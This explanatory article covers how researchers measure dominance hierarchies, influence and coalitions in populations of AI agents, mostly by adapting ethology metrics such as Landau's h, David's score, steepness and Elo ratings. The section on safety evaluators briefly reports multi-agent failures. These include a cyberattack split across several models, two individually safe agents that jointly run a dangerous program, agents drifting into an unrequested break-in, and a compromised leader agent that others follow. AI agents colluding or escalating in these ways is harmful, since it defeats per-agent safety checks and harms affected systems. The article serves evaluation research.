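# Measuring social structure in populations of AI agents: dominance, centrality, influence and coalitions

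## What is social structure in a population of AI agents, and why measure it?

Social structure in a population of AI agents is the pattern of who prevails over whom, who addresses whom and who acts together, once the agents have interacted often enough for the pattern to become stable. A population here is a set of agents that interact repeatedly in one run of an experiment or on one platform. Researchers describe these patterns with measures from two older fields, ethology (the study of animal behaviour) and network science (which treats a system as points joined by links).

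Two kinds of agent appear in this research. A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment, usually a simple game, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. It then adjusts its policy (the rule that leads from what it observes to what it does) so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A language-model agent starts from a model already trained on a large amount of human text and gets its instructions from a prompt. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines this kind of agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model carries out the actions and may add a memory.

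This difference affects how to interpret a hierarchy. A reinforcement-learning agent that yields to another is usually responding only to its own past wins and losses, whereas a language-model agent that yields to a "senior engineer" may be reproducing what people have written about seniority. The two kinds of agent overlap, since developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models better at planning and tool use. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained a language model on rewards that a whole group of agents earned together. On one data-modelling task, the agents set up their own leaderboards, shared their work on request and built on each other's results.

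### From a log to a graph

Measuring social structure starts with a log, an ordered list of events such as "A outbid B" or "C gave way to A". In a game the rules usually settle who won, but in a conversation among language-model agents a researcher has to decide whether, for example, withdrawing a proposal counts as yielding, and all the later measurements depend on that decision.

Counting the events gives an interaction matrix. Here is one for 38 contests among four imaginary agents, with winners in the rows and losers in the columns.

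| Winner | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 2 | – | 7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | – | 6 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | – |

Agent A beat B eight times and lost to B twice. Each pair of agents is a dyad, so four agents make six dyads. B and D never met, so theirs is a null dyad. Its two zeros represent missing information, not a tie.

A directed graph of these results has a point for each agent and, for each dyad, an arrow from the agent that won more often to the other. The five arrows run from A to B, C and D, from B to C, and from C to D, which fits the rank order A, B, C, D. B and D have no arrow between them. If they met and D usually won, B would dominate C, C would dominate D and D would dominate B, and no ranking can represent that cycle.

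Each step loses information. The graph drops the counts, so six wins to nil and six wins to two become the same arrow. The matrix drops the order of events. A's two losses to B may have come at the start, before the relationship settled, or at the end, as B was overtaking A. A complete log of an AI experiment preserves this order, but animal researchers have mostly had to work without it. *DomArchive* (Strauss, DeCasien and colleagues, 2022) collected 436 published datasets on animal contests, and 418 of them are matrices that don't record the sequence.

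The same method works for messages. If each cell counts how often one agent addressed another, the graph becomes a communication network, and its arrows show who contacted whom rather than who won or lost.

### Why the tools come from the study of animals

Ethologists could not ask animals about their rank, so they had to infer it from behaviour. At the age of ten, the Norwegian Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe began recording which hens pecked which. He published his first paper on the subject in 1913 (Holme, 2022, *Universality out of order*) and the work that introduced the "pecking order" in 1922. Some of his hens could peck all the others, and some were pecked by all the others. He also reported cycles in who pecked whom.

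Biologists took decades to agree on what dominance is. According to *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022), the modern consensus rests on a definition by the biologist Carlos Drews. He defined dominance as a relationship between two individuals who meet in repeated contests, in which the same one consistently wins and the other yields by default instead of escalating. An individual's rank only summarises its position in the network of these relationships. Strength and size help to explain who becomes dominant, but so do lucky early wins and contests that bystanders watch. For that reason, the DomArchive dataset excludes tournaments in which researchers paired animals off for separate duels. By the same standard, a leaderboard built from isolated head-to-head matches ranks AI models but does not describe a dominance hierarchy.

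There are precedents for studying machines the way biologists study hens. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to 2019, when researchers proposed a field of "machine behaviour" and compared its approach with ethology. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers cannot fully predict what AI agents will do from their designs, and so have to observe the agents, perturb them and interpret the results.

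Unlike hens, AI agents can talk. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes 13 language-model agents that its researchers left on a virtual island for 30 hours each. The agents reasoned in English, so the researchers could record their declared goals as well as their actions. These declarations are useful, but they do not replace observing behaviour, because an agent that calls itself the leader may have no followers. Reid and colleagues also point out that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on.

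### Rank, power, influence and coalition

The dominance relationships in the graph above fit a rank order with A at the top, but that is not enough to conclude that A runs the group.

Suppose that D, at the bottom, holds the only password to a file store that all four agents need. D loses most of its contests but can still stop the group's work. Biologists use "leverage" for the kind of asymmetry that comes from controlling a resource nobody can take by force. Power concentration is the degree to which few agents can determine outcomes for the whole population, and evidence for it has to come from those outcomes rather than from contests. Primatologists ran into a similar problem in the middle of the twentieth century, when they often used access to food or mates as a stand-in for dominance. Strauss and colleagues recount that studies then showed aggression, mating and feeding often correlated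 only weakly.

One agent influences another when its behaviour causes the other's to change. If agent C regularly does what agent B did a moment earlier, B may be influencing C, or both may be reacting to the same news at different speeds. To find out which, a researcher changes what B does, holds everything else fixed and checks whether C's behaviour changes too. The same method can test whether one agent's cheating leads its neighbours to cheat. An agent with useful knowledge can influence others without ever facing them in a contest.

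Then suppose that B and C always vote together against A. They may be a coalition, a subset of agents that act together towards an outcome. But if they run on the same model with the same prompt, they would probably vote alike even if they had never exchanged a message. They would count as a coalition only if they acted together more than the shared model and prompt would produce, for example if their agreement disappeared when the researcher cut the channel between them.

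A designer can build any of these structures into a system. In some coding tools, for example, one orchestrator agent launches worker agents and assigns them subtasks. A network measure will place the orchestrator at the centre, but this is already clear from the tool's design. Structure is emergent when it arises from the agents' interactions and is not determined by their instructions, permissions and communication channels.

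Repeating the same set-up with a new seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, helps to distinguish structure that emerged from structure the designer chose. If a different agent ends up on top, the designer did not choose the leader. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports on 300 populations of six agents in a game called Chicken Coop, and most of the hierarchies that formed appeared in only one population. The designers chose a game in which agents could be aggressive, so who dominated whom was emergent, but the existence of contests was not.

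Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether agents developed a social structure themselves or had it imposed on them. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that when trading programs rigidly execute their owners' strategies, the members of the society are the firms that run the programs, not the programs themselves. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they find that public posts alone are not enough to determine how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their users steer them. Safety evaluators should care about imposed structure too, because an orchestrator with sweeping permissions is a single point of failure no matter who granted them. The distinction matters mostly for choosing a remedy, since a redesign can change an imposed hierarchy but an emergent one may form again afterwards.

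### Chance, repeatability and meaning

Some structure appears by chance. If a fair coin set the direction of each of the five arrows in the example, 18 of the 32 possible graphs would contain no cycle, so a consistent rank order among these four agents is weak evidence of anything beyond chance. The lopsided scores are stronger evidence, because the leading agents in each dyad won 32 of the 38 contests in total, and they would average about 24 if every contest were a coin toss.

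Both calculations use a null model, a randomised or simulated version of the data in which the structure of interest is absent. *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* (Farine, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which is to build the network, compute the score, shuffle the data and recompute the score at least a thousand times, and then compare the real score with the shuffled ones. The hard part is choosing what to shuffle. Farine simulated a population in which females had stronger bonds than males, then deleted a fifth of the observations of females, as if they were harder to spot. The difference disappeared from the network. Shuffling the raw observations recovered it, but shuffling the labels on the finished network did not. A platform log that omits private messages could hide a real difference between agents in the same way.

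Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same answer when repeated. Construct validity is whether it measures what it is named after. A child's shoe size can be measured reliably, but it is not a valid measure of reading ability, although the two would correlate across a primary school because older children have bigger feet and read better. Message counts may be related to influence in the same way. A busy agent may post a lot and get many replies without changing what any other agent does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that AI benchmarks can give the same score repeatedly while missing much of what they are supposed to cover.

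The idea of construct validity comes from psychological testing, where, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains, researchers needed tests for things like personality that nobody can verify directly. Power in a population of agents can't be verified directly either. One common check is whether a new measure of power agrees with established measures of power (convergent validity) and agrees less with measures of something else, such as talkativeness (discriminant validity). But the established measures may themselves be invalid, a problem that *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) raises for benchmarks.

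### Why safety evaluators want such measures

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a group can have capabilities or goals that no member has. Their simplest example is a cyberattack split into steps that several models can carry out together, even though each model looked safe on its own.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system made of safe parts can be unsafe. The proof constructs two agents. One never asks to run a program, and the other always halts without doing harm when it runs alone. Once they can send each other numbers, the pair calls a dangerous program. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how often real agents form them.

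Experiments suggest that interaction can change agents' behaviour substantially. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), language-model agents decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. The agents judged two alerts similarly in isolation but responded to them very differently once they interacted, even before the researchers added any hostile agents. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) describes a larger, real-world case, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, as a population drifting into behaviour that no agent was asked to perform.

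Evaluators could run the whole system in a sandbox and look for harm, roughly as Reid and colleagues recommend, without measuring ranks or networks. Cherep and colleagues make an argument about single agents that gives a reason to measure these too. If two agents get the same score on a test but differ in some property, such as their strategy, the test does not identify that property. The same holds for groups. For example, two teams of twenty agents could pass a test by reaching the right answer, one through broad discussion and the other because nineteen agents follow the twentieth. If an attacker later takes over that twentieth agent, the other nineteen will follow it, and only a measure of the team's structure could have revealed this risk beforehand.

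Such a measure has to be taken on the assembled system. Reid and colleagues note that harmful group behaviour often needs time to develop, that the same starting state can lead to different outcomes, and that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents. An evaluator therefore needs many long runs before relying on a rank order or a network score.

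## How is a pecking order turned into numbers?

Researchers reduce an interaction matrix to a few scores. Some scores describe the whole group, for example by measuring how closely its dominance relationships fit a single rank order, and others rate each agent. Two groups can match on one score and differ widely on another, so a study that reports only one score gives an incomplete description of a group's structure.

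### Landau's h

The standard measure of linearity dates from the middle of the last century. Landau (1951), in *On dominance relations and the structure of animal societies*, was trying to explain why flocks of hens so often settle into a strict order, and needed a number for how close a flock came to one. Write n for the size of the group and V for the number of agents that a given agent dominates. Then

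h = 12/(n³ − n) · Σ(V − (n − 1)/2)²

where the sum runs over all agents. The average agent dominates (n − 1)/2 others, so the sum measures how far the agents depart from that average. It is largest in a strict order, where the top agent dominates everyone, the second everyone but the first, and so on down to an agent that dominates nobody. The factor in front makes h equal 1 in that case. If every agent dominates the same number of others, h is 0.

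For four agents the factor is 12/60, or 0.2. A strict order has V values of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their squared distances from 1.5 add up to 5, so h is 1. Suppose B and D from the earlier example do meet and D usually wins, so that B, C and D form a cycle below A. The V values are then 3, 1, 1 and 1, the squared distances add up to 3, and h is 0.6.

That sounds fairly orderly, but it is exactly the average that coin tosses would produce. If a coin settles each dyad, an agent's V is the number of heads in n − 1 tosses, and the variance of that number is (n − 1)/4. Adding up the n agents gives n(n − 1)/4. Since n³ − n equals n(n − 1)(n + 1), multiplying by Landau's factor leaves

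expected h by chance = 3/(n + 1)

This is 0.6 for four agents and 0.43 for six, so an h value means little without the size of the group beside it.

In small groups, h also varies a lot around its average. Of the 64 ways to direct the arrows among four agents, 24 form a strict order, so chance alone gives an h of 1 more than a third of the time. Landau worked out the distribution for six members with even odds, where a strict order appears in 720 of 32,768 cases, or about 2%.

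Landau then let the members differ in ability, with the more able member of a pair more likely to win. This moved groups towards a strict order, but they seldom got near it unless tiny differences in ability were enough to decide who dominated whom. Landau concluded that social factors, such as the members' history of earlier contests, might explain much of the order in real flocks. By the same reasoning, a high h in a population of AI agents is not evidence that higher-ranked agents are more skilled.

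The score also doesn't show who dominates whom. Landau gives two groups of five that both have V values of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so h is 0.2 for both. In one group, the member with a V of 1 dominates the member with a V of 3, while in the other, a member with a V of 2 dominates the member with a V of 3.

### When some dyads never meet

Landau's formula needs a winner in every dyad. One early way round this gave each member of a null dyad half a point, but de Vries (1995), in *An improved test of linearity in dominance hierarchies containing unknown or tied relationships*, showed that this makes the linearity score systematically too low. The half points pull both agents towards the average, as if someone had watched them fight and found them equal. De Vries's corrected score is

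h′ = h + 6u/(n³ − n)

where u is the number of unknown relationships and h includes the half points. The correction restores the variance that the half points removed, so h′ equals the average h over every way of filling the gaps by coin toss.

In the original example, where B and D have not met, the V values are 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. These give an h of 0.7, and adding 6/60 gives an h′ of 0.8. This is the average of h over the two possible outcomes between B and D. The value of h would be 1 if B won, because the group would have a strict order, and 0.6 if D won, because it would have the cycle.

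When two agents have each won half of their contests against each other, the half point records an observed tie, so it needs no correction for missing data. But *socialh*, a software package that infers hierarchies among cattle from who displaces whom at a feeding trough, counts ties as unknown relationships (Valente, Deniz and colleagues, 2022). This increases u and therefore h′, so two packages could give different scores for the same matrix.

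### Counting trios

Filling gaps by coin toss creates cycles that nobody observed. Shizuka and McDonald (2012), in *A social network perspective on measurements of dominance hierarchies*, proposed leaving the gaps alone and looking only at trios in which all three dyads have interacted. Such a trio is transitive if it has a clear top, middle and bottom, and cyclic if each member dominates one of the others. With P for the share of these trios that are transitive,

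triangle transitivity = 4(P − 0.75)

The 0.75 is the share of transitive triangles expected by chance. Three arrows can point in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, of which two make a cycle (one clockwise, one anticlockwise) and six are transitive. Multiplying by 4 rescales the remaining 0.25 to 1, so the score is 0 at chance and 1 when there are no cycles. The score is negative when a group has more cycles than expected by chance.

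In the group where A beats everyone and B, C and D form a cycle, the trios ABC, ABD and ACD are transitive and BCD is not, so P is 0.75 and triangle transitivity is 0.

Both scores therefore put this group exactly at chance, although one agent beats all the others. An evaluator who used linearity to look for a dominant agent would miss A. (A's clean sweep is itself weak evidence in so small a group, because in half of all coin-toss outcomes one of the four agents beats the other three.)

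The two scores had to agree here because every dyad has a winner. In that case, triangle transitivity equals ((n + 1)h − 3)/(n − 2), which is Landau's h shifted and rescaled so that chance falls at 0. Shizuka and McDonald therefore describe the two as essentially equivalent for complete data. The scores can differ when dyads are missing. If B and D never meet, the only complete trios are ABC and ACD. Both are transitive, so triangle transitivity is 1 while h′ is 0.8. But the score of 1 is based on only two trios, and both would be transitive nine times out of sixteen if a coin toss decided each dyad.

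### How one-sided the contests are

Everything so far uses only the direction of the arrows, and a majority of one is enough to draw an arrow. Directional consistency goes back to the counts. Add up the wins in each dyad's more frequent direction and call the total H, then add up the wins in the other direction and call that L:

directional consistency = (H − L)/(H + L)

The example's totals of 32 and 6 give a directional consistency of 26/38, or 0.68. The chance value for these dyads is about 0.28 rather than 0, because even with a fair coin one side usually ends up ahead. *Social dominance and cooperation in female vampire bats* finds the chance value by randomly reassigning the direction of each recorded event 5,000 times.

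Directional consistency doesn't measure whether the relationships between pairs form a ranking. Three agents that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, score the maximum of 1 if the same agent always wins within each pair.

### David's score and steepness

Ethologists often place each agent in a pecking order using David's score, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. *Measuring and testing the steepness of dominance hierarchies* (de Vries, Stevens and Vervaecke, 2006) sets out the calculation. It starts with Pᵢⱼ, the proportion of agent i's contests with agent j that i won.

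- w is the sum of agent i's win proportions over all opponents.
- w₂ is the same sum, with each proportion multiplied by that opponent's own w.
- l and l₂ are the corresponding sums for losses, with each proportion in l₂ multiplied by that opponent's l.

David's score is then w + w₂ − l − l₂. Losing to an agent that often loses lowers the score more than losing to a strong one. To make scores comparable across groups of different sizes, de Vries and colleagues add n(n − 1)/2 to the score and divide the result by n, which gives a normalised score between 0 and n − 1.

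The weighting by opponents' strength turns out to matter only when some dyads are missing. If every dyad has interacted, each win proportion and the matching loss proportion add up to 1, so an agent's l is (n − 1) − w. Opponent j contributes wⱼPᵢⱼ − lⱼPⱼᵢ to the difference between w₂ and l₂. Substituting for lⱼ and Pⱼᵢ turns this into

wⱼ + (n − 1)Pᵢⱼ − (n − 1)

in which opponent j's strength no longer multiplies the result of the contests. The w values of the whole group always add up to n(n − 1)/2, one point for each dyad. Summing over the opponents and adding w − l therefore gives a David's score of n·w − n(n − 1)/2, and normalising it leaves w. So in a complete matrix an agent's normalised David's score is just the sum of its win proportions. This makes sense, since all the agents have faced the same field. De Vries and colleagues call the weighting the score's crucial advantage, but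 it is an advantage only for incomplete data.

Steepness is how fast these scores fall from one rank to the next. To compute it, de Vries and colleagues order the individuals by normalised score, plot score against rank, fit a straight line and take the size of its slope. Two groups of four agents can both have a strict order and an h of 1 but differ in steepness. If the higher-ranked agent always wins, the summed win proportions are 3, 2, 1 and 0. They fall by one point per rank, so steepness is 1. If the higher-ranked agent wins only 60% of the time, the bottom agent still wins 40% of its contests. The top agent's total is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the others have 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, so steepness is 0.2.

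The published version of steepness corrects for the number of contests in each dyad. One win out of one and ten wins out of ten both give a proportion of 1, although the second is much better evidence. De Vries and colleagues replace the raw proportion with (wins + 0.5)/(contests + 1), which gives 0.75 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. If each dyad in the two imaginary groups had ten contests, their corrected steepness would be 0.91 and 0.18. In a real group of seven bonobos, the correction lowered steepness from 0.74 to 0.63.

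The test for whether a hierarchy is steeper than chance uses a null model that draws the number of wins in each dyad uniformly from 0 to m, where m is the dyad's number of contests. A given individual therefore has a 1 in 11 chance of winning all ten of ten contests, compared with 1 in 1,024 if each were decided by a fair coin. The simulated groups thus contain many lopsided relationships, but these do not form a consistent ranking. In a hierarchy that passes the test, dyads are one-sided and the same individuals tend to win across them. The bonobos passed because none of the simulated groups had a hierarchy as steep as theirs.

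The table below compares the three imaginary groups, with the same number of contests in every dyad and no correction to the win proportions.

| Four-agent group | h | Triangle transitivity | Directional consistency | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order, higher rank always wins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strict order, higher rank wins 60% | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A beats everyone, B, C and D form a cycle, the same side always wins | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

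Directional consistency and h′ can also diverge in real groups. Williamson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Social hierarchy position in female mice is associated with plasma corticosterone levels*, scored eight groups of twelve mice. Two of the groups had nearly equal directional consistency, at 0.54 and 0.57, but the first had an h′ of 0.19, slightly below the chance value of 0.23 for twelve animals, and the second had an h′ of 0.78. The mice in the first group had fairly one-sided relationships, but those relationships did not form a hierarchy.

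Even the two measures of orderliness can rank groups differently. *The socio-matrix reloaded* (Norscia and Palagi, 2015) compared two troops of ring-tailed lemurs, one of which scored higher on h′ (0.99 against 0.69) but lower on triangle transitivity (0.84 against 0.99). In that troop, 2% of the dyads had no clear relationship on record, compared with about a fifth in the other, and h′ fills those gaps at random.

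### Elo ratings and the order of events

None of these scores uses the order in which the contests happened. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, updates the ratings after every contest. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. The expected result for an agent is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

so an agent with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time. Its new rating is the old one plus K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The constant K sets how far one contest can move a rating. With K at 100, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains 24 points by winning and loses 76 by losing.

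The order of events can greatly affect an Elo rating. In the example, agent A beat agent B eight times out of ten. Suppose they started level, with K at 100. If B's two wins came first, A finishes 354 points ahead, which implies that A should win 88% of future contests. If they came last, A finishes only 49 points ahead, which implies 57%. An Elo rating can therefore show that one agent is overtaking another, but a single late upset may also distort it.

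The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve as Elo but ignores the order of results. It assigns each agent a fixed strength s and sets the probability that i beats j at sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). If an agent's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, this probability equals Elo's expected result. Bradley–Terry estimation finds the strengths that make the full set of recorded results most probable, whereas each Elo update only adjusts two ratings slightly towards the latest result. For the eight-to-two record, Bradley–Terry gives A a lead of 241 points and an 80% chance of winning. An agent that has never lost has no finite Bradley–Terry strength, because a higher value always fits the results better.

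Ethologists quickly took up Elo ratings, which by 2017 were perhaps the default method in primate research, according to *Modeling Social Dominance* (Newton-Fisher, 2017). Newton-Fisher objected to two common practices. The first was starting every animal at the same rating. In an established group, this makes the early ratings wrong, and they stay unreliable until enough contests have accumulated. The second was using the same K for every contest. For wild chimpanzees, Newton-Fisher set K at 50 for a threat from a distance and at 375 for a long or seriously injuring attack, while admitting that the scale was somewhat arbitrary. Equal starting ratings suit AI agents that have just begun to interact, but not agents that carry over memories from an earlier run.

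Newton-Fisher also checked the ratings against separate behaviour, which few studies of dominance do. Subordinate chimpanzees give a "pant-grunt" to their superiors, so a pant-grunt from a higher-rated male to a lower-rated one exposes an error in the ratings.

Many datasets don't record the order of contests. In that case researchers can put the contests in random order, compute Elo ratings, repeat this many times and average the results. The average doesn't depend on any one order, and the spread between shuffles indicates how certain each rating is. *Individual differences drive social hierarchies in male mouse societies* uses this method and reports a score for how repeatable the ratings are, along with steepness, transitivity and stability. But shuffling a complete log would erase the evidence that B was overtaking A, so a study of AI agents has reason to compute the ratings in the true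 order as well.

Newer software includes this uncertainty in the group scores. The *EloSteepness* package, documented on R-universe, calculates steepness from Elo-type ratings and returns a range of plausible values instead of a single number. According to its tutorial, this method performs better than the classical calculation from David's scores.

Different methods of rating the same animals may agree only loosely. Valente and colleagues rated a herd of 37 young bulls from 54,346 displacements at the trough, and the correlation between David's scores and Elo ratings was 0.42, possibly because David's score pools the whole three weeks while Elo gives more weight to recent events. A claim that an agent ranks third should therefore name the method used.

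### What a single rating hides

Any method that gives each agent one number ranks the agents in a line, so it cannot represent a cycle. When B, C and D beat one another in a cycle, Bradley–Terry estimation gives them equal strengths and predicts an even contest in each pair, even if the same agent in that pair always wins. Elo ratings for the three stay close together, and their order mostly reflects who won last.

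Ranking agents in a single line can also order pairs that never met. *A novel approach for dominance assessment in gregarious species* (Douglas, Ngonga Ngomo and Hohmann, 2017) describes a group in which A beat B three times, B beat C twice and B beat D once. C and D never met, but David's score and Elo would both place D above C. The paper proposes a method called ADAGIO, which leaves such pairs unranked. It deletes the weakest arrows in the graph's cycles until no cycles remain, then treats two agents as comparable only if a chain of arrows leads from one to the other. In 12,000 simulated datasets, it recovered the true ranks with less error than the older methods. Because ADAGIO removes cycles, a researcher who wants to know whether there were any has to count them first.

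Researchers already use these ratings for language-model agents. In *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (Bailey, 2025), agents discussed open-ended policy problems, and a judge then compared their answers to common questions in pairs. Bailey ranked the agents by Elo, by a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties, and by AlphaRank, a game-theoretic method that can represent cycles. On all three, agents that could revise their own instructions during the discussions ranked higher than agents that could not. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from forcing the agents into a single order. But like other leaderboards built from separate matches, these ratings do not describe a dominance hierarchy.

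### What published animal data look like

A triad census counts how often each possible pattern of arrows occurs among a network's trios. McDonald and Shizuka (2012) applied it to 40 published datasets on animals from ants to elephants. All 40 had significantly more transitive trios and fewer cycles than random networks, and were steeper than random sequences of contests would produce.

In a larger survey three years later, *The network motif architecture of dominance hierarchies*, Shizuka and McDonald (2015) collected data on 172 groups from 113 studies. For each group, they generated 1,000 randomised networks that kept the record of who had interacted with whom but gave each arrow a random direction. Transitive trios were more common than in the randomised networks in 97% of the groups, and cycles were rarer in 99%. The clear exception was a group of captive female gorillas, which had more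 cycles than expected. The share of dyads that researchers had seen interact explained some of the differences between groups, and so did how often the top-ranked individual took part in contests. Neither the kind of animal nor captivity explained the differences.

The 2015 survey also counted trios with one null dyad, which triangle transitivity ignores. Of the 138 groups with null dyads, 80% had an excess of trios in which one animal dominated two others that had never met. Chains, in which A dominates B and B dominates C but A and C have never met, were scarce in 89% of the groups. If the two subordinates in the first kind of trio later meet, the trio becomes transitive whoever wins, whereas a chain becomes a cycle if A and C meet and C wins. A group that forms few chains early on has few opportunities for cycles later, so its order may be largely settled before all its members have met.

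Douglas and colleagues reviewed 316 datasets and found that 73.7% were not strongly linear, by the common standard of an h′ above 0.90. This is compatible with the finding that animal groups usually have far fewer cycles than chance would produce, because such groups can still fall short of 0.90, especially since null dyads pull h′ down.

These surveys are an imperfect baseline for AI populations. Shizuka and McDonald found their data mainly by searching for the phrase "dominance hierarchy", and biologists who saw no hierarchy in a group had less reason to publish a matrix under that heading. The survey also excluded groups of five or fewer because the measures are unreliable at that size, but many multi-agent experiments use groups that small.

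| Score | Question it answers | Value by chance | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau's h | How close are the relationships to a single rank order? | 3/(n + 1) | Margins of victory, null dyads |
| h′ | The same, with unknown dyads filled by coin toss | 3/(n + 1) | Margins of victory |
| Triangle transitivity | Are cycles rarer than chance among complete trios? | 0 | Margins of victory, trios with a null dyad |
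| Directional consistency | How one-sided are the contests within dyads? | Above 0, higher when dyads have few contests | Whether the relationships form ranks |
| Normalised David's score | How successful is each agent against the others? | (n − 1)/2 on average | Order of events, cycles |
| Steepness | How much does success fall from one rank to the next? | Above 0, found by simulation | Order of events, cycles |
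| Elo rating | How strong is each agent now, given the sequence of results? | Roughly equal ratings | Cycles |
| Bradley–Terry strength | Which fixed strengths best explain all the results? | Roughly equal strengths | Order of events, cycles |

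## How far do the scores depend on group size and the amount of data?

Steepness, linearity and directional consistency all change with group size or the number of recorded contests, even when the animals or agents behave the same way. Ethologists have known about this for decades, but a November 2026 survey of primates suggests that it undermines many comparisons between groups.

### Evidence from monkeys and apes

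Spicher, Huchard and Lukas (2026), in *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups*, tested whether the two sexes form different kinds of hierarchy. They calculated all three scores for 156 interaction matrices (99 of females, 57 of males) from 80 studies of 38 species. They also tested how the scores varied with the number of interactions, the number of individuals and sparseness (the share of null dyads).

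| Score | Sparseness | Number of interactions | Number of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness | −0.79 [−1.54, −0.06] | +0.24 [0.16, 0.33] | +0.16 [0.04, 0.28] |
| Linearity | −0.83 [−0.98, −0.69] | +0.04 [−0.07, 0.15] | −0.48 [−0.62, −0.33] |
| Directional consistency | +0.11 [−0.01, 0.24] | −0.14 [−0.24, −0.04] | not reported |

Each cell gives a regression coefficient, which is positive if the score rises with that property of the data. The brackets show an 89% credible interval, which has an 89% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The columns use different units, so coefficient sizes can't be compared across columns.

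The sexes did not differ on any of the three scores. The estimated difference in steepness was −0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.04. Spicher and colleagues consider this inconclusive, because the scores may mostly reflect how often the animals interacted and how many of those interactions researchers saw. They conclude that researchers can rank individuals within a group but still lack good measures for comparing hierarchies between groups.

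These correlations could be partly biological. Animals that fight more often may really have more settled relationships, since winning one contest can make an animal more likely to win the next. Larger groups tend to have more contests. Because Spicher and colleagues tested each property in a separate model, the coefficient for group size may include some of the effect of extra data.

To isolate the effect of the amount of data, they recalculated steepness for the eight chimpanzee matrices as if observers had seen only half of the interactions. This left the group size, null dyads and win proportions unchanged, so steepness should have stayed the same, but it fell in seven of the eight matrices. If halving the data made no systematic difference, steepness would fall in seven or more matrices only about 3.5% of the time.

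The result is awkward because Spicher and colleagues used a newer, Bayesian version of steepness based on Elo ratings, which Huang, Arlet and colleagues (2024) had described as unbiased in *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates*. Huang, Arlet and colleagues also used the older version, based on David's scores, which they considered highly dependent on the amount of data. The software's tutorial on R-universe points to a likely reason for the drop. The model starts by assuming that an animal without any recorded contests is average, and only data can change its rating. In the tutorial's example, one of seven badgers had a single recorded contest, which it lost. Its estimated score was 1.91, where the average is 3, but anything from almost 0 to about 5 was plausible. With few contests, all the ratings stay closer to the average and the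 hierarchy looks flatter.

### How a short record changes the scores

The older version of steepness has a similar bias, and here the arithmetic is simple. The corrected win proportion from the previous section can also be written as

D = P − (P − 0.5)/(m + 1)

where P is the raw win proportion and m is the dyad's number of contests. The correction pulls P towards 0.5, and the pull is stronger when m is small.

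Suppose four agents form a strict order in which the higher-ranked agent has won every contest. If the record in each dyad is 2–0, D is 0.83 for the winner and 0.17 for the loser. The four normalised scores are then 2.5, 1.83, 1.17 and 0.5, so steepness is 0.67. If the record is 20–0, D is 0.98 for the winner and steepness is 0.95. In general, when every dyad has m contests, the correction multiplies steepness by m/(m + 1).

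The score depends on both how dominant the agents are and how much evidence there is, and a reader can't separate the two from a value of 0.67 alone.

Using raw proportions has the opposite effect and can make a hierarchy look steeper than it is. If four evenly matched agents each met every other agent once, their raw steepness would average about 0.68, because every contest has a winner and the calculation sorts the agents by success before it fits the line. Software by Leiva and de Vries offers both versions, so a study needs to state which one it used.

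Directional consistency is also too high when dyads have few contests. If each dyad has met only once, it is always 1. If a fair coin decides every contest, it averages 0.5 with two contests per dyad, 0.25 with ten and 0.18 with twenty. Spicher and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the decline they found, which is that the longer observers watch, the more likely they are to see an act that goes against the usual direction. A population can therefore appear both steeper and less one-sided as its log gets longer, without any change in behaviour.

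### Null dyads and linearity

Linearity depends more on null dyads, because h′ fills them by coin toss. Suppose a group has a strict order, but only a share k of its dyads have ever met. If the missing dyads are a random selection, then

average h′ = k² + (1 − k²) × 3/(n + 1)

where n is the size of the group. The formula contains k² because Landau's h depends on pairs of results that share an agent, and a coin toss in either result cancels that pair's contribution on average. What remains is the chance value, 3/(n + 1), which itself falls as the group grows.

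| Share of dyads that have met | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Every group in this table has a perfect order.

Norscia and Palagi compared two lemur troops, and the formula accounts for the lower of their h′ scores. The lower-scoring troop had 13 members, and 20.5% of its dyads were unknown. A strict order with the same group size and gaps would have an average h′ of 0.71, and the troop scored 0.69. It also had almost no cycles, so its low score probably reflects missing data rather than a disorderly hierarchy.

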